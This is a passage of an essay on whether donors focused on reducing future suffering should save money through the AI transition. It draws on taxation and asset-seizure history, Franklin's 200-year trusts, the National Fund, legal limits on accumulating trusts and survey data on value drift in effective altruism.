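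Inflation wiped out Germany's debts from the First World War. A dollar cost about 4 marks in 1914 and 4.2 trillion in November 1923. After the Second World War, Japan taxed the largest private fortunes at up to 90%, while West Germany charged owners half the value of their assets but let them pay over about thirty years. Shareholders lost almost everything in Russia after 1917 and in mainland China after 1949.

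For a fund held until 2050, a single 50% levy reduces the final value as much as losing 2.8% every year, and a 90% levy as much as losing 9.1% every year. Charities often pay no tax on their own income, but the companies they own still pay tax before distributing dividends, and inflation hurts exempt investors too. A global index limits what any one country can take, since a fund spread equally over 20 countries loses only 5% if one of them seizes everything. The index offers less protection if a world war or the AI transition leads many governments to seize assets at once.

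An excess-profits tax would also reduce the gains that make the AI transition attractive to investors. Suppose AI raises the annual return on shares to 20%, and governments tax everything above 5% at 80%. Investors would keep 8% a year, so over ten years their money would grow 2.2-fold instead of 6.2-fold.

Ideas for sharing AI wealth would affect the fund in different ways. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares to a fund for all American adults. This would halve a 5% return for existing shareholders. Trammell and Patel consider steep worldwide taxes on large holdings of capital, with higher taxes on large inheritances. They also discuss making individuals spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations already must. Such a rule would target patient savers, because their fortunes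 would otherwise outgrow everyone else's.

Other proposals would help the fund by letting an index own companies it would otherwise miss. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public, or harder for them to stay private. They also mention Bostrom's proposal to merge the leading AI projects into a few large public companies, regulated like utilities.

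Investors could easily move capital abroad, which would limit how much any single government could tax it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its taxes. If she puts all new investment in the other country, she will have twice as much there as in the first after about a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. Trammell and Patel therefore think effective taxation would need close international cooperation, which may be harder to achieve after automation. A suffering reducer might welcome such cooperation as protection against war, even though it would make her savings easier to tax.

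### Would property rights survive?

Investors usually assume that people who own shares before a period of rapid growth will still own them afterwards. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks it is contradictory to imagine that AI does everything while property law stays the same.

Trammell and Patel give two reasons why a democracy might become more willing to redistribute wealth. The government would no longer need to let people keep a large share of their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited capital as less deserved than wages. Such redistribution could be peaceful and popular and make most people better off, but it would still take money from the fund and give it to people who would mostly spend it on things other than reducing s-risks.

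Without democracy, the fund would depend on rulers who had little reason to protect it. Today, owners can appeal to courts, voters and officials, and rulers need the cooperation of workers and soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it can weaken explicit means of control such as voting and consumer choice, even without a sudden takeover.

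Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They suggest that people can have power because others need them for production or because they can cause destruction, and that a society might find a safe way to preserve the second kind after losing the first. One of the people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in a comment on their essay that biological weapons threaten humans more than they threaten states that run on machines, and that any self-interested state would want to reduce the danger from a population able to use them. The reply is persuasive about violence, but states may keep protecting property for other reasons. Lenders and trading partners might insist on it, or the AI systems that run the courts might keep applying old law.

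*How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a forum post, examines what owners keep when the political order behind their property collapses. Revolutionary governments in France confiscated the land of nobles who had fled. Some families eventually received compensation, but the restored monarchy didn't approve it until 1825, more than thirty years later. If a fund intended for one critical period were compensated after a similar delay, the money would arrive too late to use in that period.

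### What money could buy in 2050

Even if the fund survives, people disagree about whether saving for the period after AGI is a good strategy. In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), L Rudolf L argues that labour-replacing AI will make existing powers more effective and entrenched. Critics have taken this to mean that people should save for that period. One commenter replied that the economy may well still use money then, but that saving now to spend it then is a bad strategy. Another answered that people should plan for long-lasting futures that they can affect, so futures in which everyone soon dies hardly matter to the decision. They later added that those futures do reduce the value of saving, though not by much unless they are likely.

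A suffering reducer may find nothing useful to buy even if the future is long and rich. She could fund excellent research on which digital minds suffer, but it would help only if the people or AI systems in charge wanted to read it. If a few of them controlled most of the computing power, they could already do better research than she could afford.

The opposite view is that a peaceful settlement between powerful parties might divide the future partly according to wealth. Each party would want terms that the others could accept, and existing property is an obvious starting point. Owners would probably prefer this to a fight, especially if they didn't know who would win. In a note to Trammell and Patel's essay, Patel describes the extreme case, in which the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors control all the galaxies.

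In that case, even a small fund would be worth a lot. If the world's private wealth is roughly $500 trillion, $10 million is one part in 50 million. The same share of 10 billion reachable galaxies would be 200 galaxies. A suffering reducer has little use for galaxies of her own, so she could trade them for promises about how other owners treat the minds they create. If avoiding suffering takes 0.1% of those owners' resources, her 200 galaxies could compensate the owners of 200,000.

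That is still only 0.002% of the total, and she would need a way to make the buyers keep their promises over enormous distances. Paying people not to cause suffering would also give others a reason to threaten it. The trade makes most sense with owners who are indifferent to suffering and would avoid it for a small payment, and least with anyone who would create suffering minds to get paid to stop.

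Her relative wealth matters more here than the size of the fund. If she earns 5% a year for a decade while the world's wealth grows by 20% a year, her share of it falls to about a quarter of what it was. She could buy more computing than before, but would get a far smaller share of anything divided according to wealth. Trammell and Patel advise people who want a large share and start with little to take unusual risks, although they will probably go bust. This is poor advice for a small s-risk fund meant to pay for research, because even a modest amount may be useful for that.

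### The break-even rule with a transition in the middle

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose the fund has ten ordinary years, then a decade of transition starting around 2037, then four more ordinary years before the end of 2050. In each ordinary year, it earns 5% and has a 2% chance of losing everything to seizure, fraud or a collapse of the financial system. The table varies only the assumptions about the transition decade and shows how much influence each dollar must have in 2050 for waiting to break even.

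| Return during the transition decade | 2% yearly chance of loss | 10% yearly chance of loss | 20% yearly chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (shares miss the gains) | 0.82 times today's | 1.9 times | 6.2 times |
| 5% | 0.50 times | 1.2 times | 3.8 times |
| 8% (20% with the excess-profits tax) | 0.38 times | 0.89 times | 2.9 times |
| 20% | 0.13 times | 0.31 times | 1.0 times |
| Chance that the fund survives to 2050 | 62% | 26% | 8% |

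Share returns in a good decade can offset a 10% yearly risk of loss, but even a 20% return only just offsets a 20% risk. All the figures assume that money still has some use in 2050. If there is only a one-in-four chance that money can still affect s-risks, then in the futures where it can, each dollar must have four times the influence shown. With a 5% return and a 10% chance of loss, each dollar would need 4.7 times today's influence.

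Treating returns and losses as independent can also make saving look too good. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, shares return 20% a year during the transition and the yearly chance of loss is 20%. In the other, shares earn nothing and the yearly chance of loss is 2%. Multiplying the fund's average growth by its average chance of survival gives an expected 2.5 times the original money. But most of the growth happens in the future where the fund probably disappears, so the correct expected value is 1.1 times the original money.

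A saver can spend the fund before the worst decade. After ten ordinary years, it will have grown 1.33-fold in expectation, so waiting breaks even when a dollar then has 75% of the influence it has today. Holding the fund from then until 2050, with a 5% return and a 10% yearly chance of loss during the transition, makes sense only if a dollar will have about 1.6 times as much influence in 2050 as it had just before the transition. For work on AI conflict, influence will more likely have collapsed by then. For space settlement, it might have risen that much, but only if whoever decides how to settle other planets still has a reason to bargain with her.

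## Franklin's 200-year trusts and the people who leave a movement

A fund that survives crashes and levies can still fail its founder if later managers spend the money on something else. This value drift is part of the break-even rule's h, the yearly chance of losing the money or its purpose. Value drift also affects groups that save nothing, since their members can lose interest and leave. Benjamin Franklin's two trusts are a useful test for funds because he wrote down what he wanted, how much money he expected and when the managers should spend it.

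### A thousand pounds for each city

Franklin's *Codicil to his Will* (1789) left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Loans from two friends had helped him set up as a printer, and he wanted to do the same for other young men. The managers were to lend between £15 and £60 at 5% interest to married craftsmen under 25. Borrowers had to have served an apprenticeship in the town, and two respectable citizens had to guarantee each loan. Borrowers repaid a tenth of the principal every year, and the managers lent the money out again.

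Franklin calculated that £1,000 would grow to £131,000 in a century at 5%. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for another hundred years. At the same rate, that would grow to £4,061,000, of which £1,061,000 would go to the city and £3 million to its state. He did not presume to plan any further, and admitted that it was perhaps "a vain fancy" to expect the scheme to run without interruption.

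Appalachian State University's *Ben's Life and Will* puts the target for the first century at about $582,000. Boston's fund reached about $391,000, two-thirds of the target, and Philadelphia's reached less than half of Boston's total. Boston used most of its payout to found a trade school, with help from Andrew Carnegie. Philadelphia gave its payout to the Franklin Institute, a science museum.

Woltman (1990), in *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*, reported that the trusts held $4.5 million in Boston and $520,000 in Philadelphia at the end of their second century. The Philadelphia figure is probably the city's share alone. Franklin left the city 26% of the final sum, so the whole Philadelphia fund would have been about $2.0 million. The two funds would then total $6.5 million, which matches the combined figure for 1991 in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of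 virtue* (Yenawine, 1995). Franklin's forecast was equivalent to $36 million.

The growth rate g has to allow for the payout after the first century. If Boston paid out the share that Franklin specified, and £1,000 was worth $4,444, then

4,444 × (1+g)^200 × 31/131 = 4,500,000,

and g is 4.3% a year. For the figures after inflation, the table uses an estimate from *Ben Franklin’s Gift That Keeps On Giving* that £1,000 in 1790 was worth roughly $100,000 in 2008 dollars.

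| | Franklin's plan | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value after 200 years | $18 million each | $4.5 million | about $2.0 million |
| Share of the planned sum | | 25% | 11% |
| Yearly growth | 5% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Yearly growth after inflation | | about 2.9% | about 2.5% |

Boston's fund grew 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than Franklin had planned, which left it with a quarter of the sum he expected after two centuries. Both funds earned much less than the 5% a year after inflation that a patient donor might hope for from shares today.

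### How the loans lost their purpose

Franklin assumed that Boston and Philadelphia would always have young craftsmen who needed a small loan to open a workshop. Factories then replaced many workshops, fewer people served apprenticeships, and £60 no longer paid for the tools and premises a business needed. Yenawine finds that the managers in both cities failed to keep lending to individuals, and that courts had to step in to stop abuses. Boston's managers placed much of the money with an insurance company, which invested it. From about 1940, Philadelphia lent most of its fund to home buyers.

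Politicians had appointed most of the people who decided what to do with the money in 1990. Philadelphia's mayor consulted a committee of Franklin scholars, which recommended grants to local high-school students and recent graduates who needed more training in a trade, a craft or applied science. It also recommended investing the fund and urged the city to try to build it up to $2 million. In Boston, the city, the state and the trade school all had an interest in the money. A city official told Woltman that Massachusetts was entitled to about 20% of it, although Franklin had left the state 74%. The money eventually went to the school.

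Franklin would probably have approved of training grants. If he had valued them half as much as his loans, the drift would have reduced the fund's value to him by the equivalent of 0.35% a year over 200 years. If he had valued them only a tenth as much, the loss would have been 1.1% a year, still much less than the fund's yearly growth. So slow drift doesn't have to ruin a long investment when the aim is popular and the nearest substitute is almost as good. A suffering reducer has less room for error, because if her successors used the money to help humanity spread through space as quickly as possible, she might consider that worse than losing it.

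Franklin's trusts cannot show how often long-term funds fail, which is the evidence MacAskill's inductive argument needs. Both trusts lasted 200 years, while fewer than one fund in fifty would last that long at a 2% yearly chance of loss. But people still write about them partly because they lasted and partly because Franklin was famous, and his fame also gave both cities a reason to look after them. Estimating the failure rate properly would require a list of all the long-term funds set up around 1790, including forgotten ones.

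### A fund that could never be spent

In 1928 the banker Gaspard Farrer anonymously gave £500,000 to start Britain's National Fund. The trustees were to let it grow until, together with other gifts, it could pay off the entire national debt. By 2022 the fund held about £600 million, but the debt had reached about £2.3 trillion, nearly 4,000 times as much. The fund had grown by almost 8% a year and the debt by just over 6%. At those rates, the fund would have needed almost six more centuries to catch up. That year the High Court ordered that the money go towards reducing the debt.

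The National Fund's trustees never abandoned its purpose, but the money did no good for 94 years because Farrer had tied the spending to a condition they had no realistic chance of meeting. Franklin's fixed dates were crude, but they arrived, and his fund made loans in the meantime. People trying to reduce suffering could repeat Farrer's mistake by saving their money until researchers know for certain which digital minds can suffer.

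Lawmakers and judges have restricted this kind of saving for more than two centuries. The merchant Peter Thellusson died in 1797, leaving most of his fortune to accumulate until all his living sons and grandsons had died. Parliament feared that such wills would create enormous private fortunes, so it limited such accumulation in 1800. English law no longer restricts accumulation in new private trusts, but it generally lets charitable trusts accumulate income for at most 21 years. This limit doesn't apply to rises in share prices, so it restricts a fund less if its shares pay small dividends.

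American courts ask whether it is reasonable for a charitable trust to accumulate its income. Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, set up trusts that were to grow for 500 to 1,000 years and then pay for the government of Pennsylvania. The state's Supreme Court struck down the accumulation in 1979, so the trusts had to pay out their income every year. Most of it went to a Unitarian charity.

Private foundations in the United States must also pay out roughly 5% of their investments each year. At the 6.6% real return on American shares since 1900, a foundation that paid out 5% would grow to 1.5 times its original size over 30 years, compared with 6.8 times if it paid out nothing. The foundation can spend the payouts on s-risk research, but the rule makes a purely patient strategy impossible. Donor-advised funds face no such rule, so they are the easiest American option for someone who wants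 to save for decades.

### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge started a modern fund of this kind in 2021, after almost two years of preparation. According to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, it began with $1 million and would become an independent charity once it held $100 million, or after ten years if it held at least $10 million by then. At $10 million it could start buying stakes in private companies, and at $100 million it could pay its own costs.

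The fund held $3,249,320 in November 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page. It would have to grow by 25% a year to reach $10 million by late 2031. At a 5% return it would reach only $4.1 million, and new donors would have to supply the other $5.9 million. Founders Pledge still pays all the running costs, so for now the fund's survival depends on an organisation with many other priorities.

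It has made three grants, of $2,000, $2,600 and $5,393, which together come to about 0.3% of the fund. The latest went to METR, a group that measures how quickly AI systems are becoming more capable. Founders Pledge makes one small grant a year for practice and saves the rest for an exceptional opportunity, which may be centuries away.

Five years are too few to show whether the fund will keep its aims. Its small size is more informative. Donors in the movement give hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but little of that has gone to this fund, even though it is ready-made and has well-known advisers. The fund would also be an odd choice for someone focused on reducing suffering. Although one of its five committee members used to work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, its objective is to safeguard the future of humanity, and most people who share that objective do not give priority to suffering.

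### How many people leave

People can drift from a cause much faster than funds do. The best data come from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find the most effective ways to do good. Many suffering reducers belong to it. In *More empirical data on value drift*, Todd (2020) reviewed six samples and counted people as dropouts only if they had both stopped engaging with the movement and stopped doing work that its members commonly consider high-impact.

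In *Empirical data on value drift*, Savoie (2018) reports that of 22 acquaintances who gave about 10% of their income, 14 had stopped five years later. Of 16 who gave half their income or did something equivalent, seven (44%) no longer did so. But most of those seven had only reduced their giving to around 10%, so by Todd's definition perhaps two of the 16 (12.5%) had dropped out.

Todd and his colleagues also checked a list of 69 people who attended a 2014 retreat run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Six years later, ten had dropped out, including only one of the 24 speakers and none of the 14 staff. Todd concluded that friends and colleagues in the movement protect people from drifting away. This is plausible, but the most committed people are also the most likely to become speakers, so the sample cannot separate the two effects.

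Broader samples show faster losses. In *EA Survey 2018*, Wildeford compared the number of people who took the movement's survey in its early years with the number who later reported having joined by then. About 60% seemed to remain after four or five years. Matching people by email address gave only 16%, probably because many had changed their address or left it out. Members of the charity Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of their income. Wildeford also cites the charity's 2014 estimate that 5.8% of members stopped donating each year.

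CEA (2021) found a similar gap in retention between core members and other participants. Between 50% and 70% of the people who took part in one of its projects in 2020 did so again in 2021. It put retention at 95.3% among attendees at one online conference who worked for effective altruism organisations.

*Retention in EA* uses a study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, as a comparison from outside the movement. Twenty years later, 48% of the volunteers were active in some social movement, compared with 33% of applicants who had not gone. Many were no longer working for the same cause, so the figures measure whether people stayed active more than whether they kept the same aims.

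The table converts these results to yearly rates and assumes that each rate stays constant.

| Group | Yearly loss | Left after 10 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd's estimate for about 500 highly engaged people | 2.1% | 81% | 53% |
| Everyone at the 2014 retreat | 2.6% | 77% | 46% |
| Freedom Summer volunteers | 3.6% | 69% | 33% |
| Giving What We Can members in 2014 | 5.8% | 55% | 17% |
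| Savoie's larger donors | 10.9% | 32% | 3% |
| People who took the 2014 survey | 12.0% | 28% | 2% |

Assuming a constant dropout rate is probably too pessimistic over 30 years, because newcomers leave more often than long-standing members. Todd guessed that 10% of the most engaged people would leave in the first five years, 7% of the remainder in the next five, and 15% of those left over the following twenty. That leaves 71% after 30 years, compared with 53% at a constant rate. He had no data beyond ten years, and most members were too young to show how middle age would affect dropout.

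A study of pledgers shows the same slowing. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, modelled the share who record a donation t years after pledging as

P(t) = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t.

The share falls from 59% in the first year to 29% five years later, and then hardly changes. Taken literally, the formula implies that almost nobody leaves after that, but about ten years of data is too little to establish this. Pledgers do not have to record their gifts, so some apparent dropouts still donate, although surveys found no strong sign that most of them do. The records also miss some real dropouts, because some recurring donations stay listed after the donor has stopped paying.

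In 2026, Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reported that pledgers stop giving faster than the organization had previously estimated, but that those who stay give more over time. Total donations can therefore fall less than the number of donors, as long as the movement keeps its richest members.

Under the break-even rule, if influence stays constant, a donor with a 5% return should wait only if h is below about 4.8%. A typical pledger who saves in her own name would fail that test because her chance of drifting is 5.8% a year, even before counting any risk to the money. One of Todd's most engaged people would just pass, because a 2.1% chance of drifting and a 2% chance of losing the money add up to about 4.1% a year.

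### A few people inside a larger movement

Suffering reducers depend on very few people. Suppose three people understand why an s-risk fund exists and what it should wait for, and each has a 2.1% chance of leaving each year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one remains after 30 years is 90%. With a 5.8% yearly chance of leaving, it is 42%. But colleagues influence one another, and if the three always left together, the chances would fall to 53% and 17%. A few resignations can change the direction of a small organisation, as happened at the Center on Long-Term Risk, while a movement of thousands can lose half its members and keep its aims.

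Retention surveys also miss the kind of drift that should worry suffering reducers most. A researcher who moves from s-risks to general AI safety still does work that other effective altruists consider high-impact, so Todd would count her as having stayed, even though she may have left from a suffering reducer's point of view. The larger field can offer her more jobs and colleagues and better funding, and she may gradually adopt its priorities without deciding to.

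That larger movement's priorities have also changed. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* covers surveys from 2015 to 2024. Only AI risks and animal welfare gained support steadily, while support for research on which causes to prioritize fell to its lowest level in 2024. Suffering reducers can find allies in both AI safety and animal advocacy. But animal advocates mostly work on present suffering, and AI safety researchers mostly work on preventing human extinction or loss of control. Work on suffering in the far future could therefore lose people to both causes.

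Being absorbed has some advantages. A former s-risk researcher who now works at an AI company may persuade colleagues to avoid a rule that blocks safe Pareto improvements, which she would have struggled to do from outside. Suffering reducers gain from her move if she still cares about suffering and has some influence there. They gain much less if they were also relying on her to manage a fund.

### Drift or a justified change of mind

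A patient strategy is supposed to let people change their minds. Saving for 30 years to learn more would be pointless if the trustees were then forbidden to act on what they had learned. The difficulty is to give them this freedom without also letting them drift away from the goal of reducing suffering.

People's reasons for leaving help to tell the two apart. For *Value drift in the effective altruism movement* (2019), Jurczyk interviewed 18 members. Those who had drifted often mentioned losing touch with the community, competing values or burnout. If someone stops working on s-risks because she is exhausted, her leaving is not evidence about whether the work was worthwhile. Eighteen interviews, mostly with people who had not drifted much, cannot show how common each reason is.

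A fair test of a change of mind is whether the person can name the fact or argument that caused it, and whether her earlier self would have accepted it as relevant. Boston and Philadelphia had a good reason to stop looking for married apprentices, because the trades had changed. Philadelphia's home loans are harder to defend, because Franklin wanted to help people start businesses. Clifton's resignation over cluelessness passes the test, whether or not his conclusion was right. The test is imperfect, since clever people can find arguments for what they already want to do, so a change of mind that brings a higher salary or pleases new friends needs closer examination.

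How much freedom successors should have depends on how likely they are to keep the aim. In the earlier example of a project that might avert suffering or cause it, going ahead regardless was worth 10 units, and being free to stop after bad news was worth 32. If trustees who drift from the aim would achieve nothing, that freedom is worth giving them as long as their chance of keeping the aim is above 31%. If they would instead spend the money on something that causes 20 units of suffering, the threshold rises to 58%. Keeping the chance above 58% over 30 years requires a drift rate below 1.8% a year, which is less than Todd's constant-rate estimate for the most engaged people.

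### What a founder can do about it

The simplest protection is a deadline for spending the money. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, disliked perpetual endowments and required his foundation to spend everything within 25 years of his death. It closed in 1948, well before the deadline. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* says that the founders of Good Ventures, its main funder, want to give away their money in their lifetimes. That would let them judge for themselves whether new evidence justifies a change of plan.

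A deadline can also come at the wrong time. Someone saving to influence space settlement who must spend everything by 2045 could have no money left for decisive negotiations in 2060. A better trigger for spending would be an event, such as the first serious talks about who may leave the Solar System. A final date would still be needed to avoid repeating the National Fund if no such event occurs.

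The mandate should be strict about the aim and flexible about the method. Franklin set strict rules about borrowers' age, marriage and training, and those rules went out of date. He was much less strict about public works, allowing anything that made the town more convenient or agreeable, and the cities could still follow that wording a century later. He also recommended piping water to Philadelphia from Wissahickon Creek, but he left the choice to the city, which began pumping from the Schuylkill River in 1801. An s-risk fund might commit to preventing extreme suffering in any being that can feel it, and mention surrogate goals only as an example of a method.

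Choosing the successors is harder. Franklin named offices instead of people. In Boston he chose the selectmen, who ran the town, and the ministers of its oldest Episcopal, Congregational and Presbyterian churches. Boston became a city in 1822 and no longer had selectmen, so courts later had to decide who should manage the money. A board that appoints its own successors avoids that problem but can drift a little with every appointment. Suffering reducers could draw trustees from several organisations and let any two of them block a change of aim. This would slow drift, but it would not stop it if most candidates work together and read the same things.

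Writing down the reasons takes almost no effort. Philadelphia's committee could still read why Franklin thought skilled trades mattered, and it stayed close to his purpose. A modern founder can do better by recording which evidence should and should not make the trustees give up a project. The trustees can still ignore the document, but it will be harder for them to pretend they are following it.

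Individuals can also guard against value drift. *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift* advises people to spend time with others who share their values, and not to assume that they are less likely to drift than everyone else. Spending time with like-minded people probably works, but it protects mistaken beliefs as well as sound ones. Someone working to reduce suffering whose friends all agree with her will hear few good reasons to reconsider, so at least one of her close advisers should be a critic.

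### Should a fund live that long?

Some critics would object to a fund that kept its aims perfectly for centuries, because it would let dead people direct the resources of the living. Its trustees would answer to no voters or customers, and compound growth would give them more power every year. If a fund earned 5% a year while the world's wealth grew by 2%, its share of that wealth would rise about 330-fold in 200 years. A $10 million fund would then own about one part in 150,000 of the world's wealth, but a $100 billion foundation would own more than 6%.

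The objection hardly applies to today's s-risk funds, which are tiny and mostly intended to be spent within a few decades. It is stronger against Trammell's thousand-year plan, which depends on acquiring a large share of the world's wealth. A government would probably stop such a fund long before then, by requiring payouts or seizing the money, so the plan may fail for the same reason people object to it.

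Suffering reducers have their own reason to dislike very large, permanent funds. Other people can set them up too, and an intolerant or cruel founder could try to enforce his wishes for centuries, perhaps with AI trustees whose goals never change. A large fund would also be an attractive target for the malevolent people whom suffering reducers want to keep out of power. They could support a legal limit of about 50 years on how long any fund can accumulate money. This would interfere little with their own saving, since their strongest reasons to save concern the next few decades.
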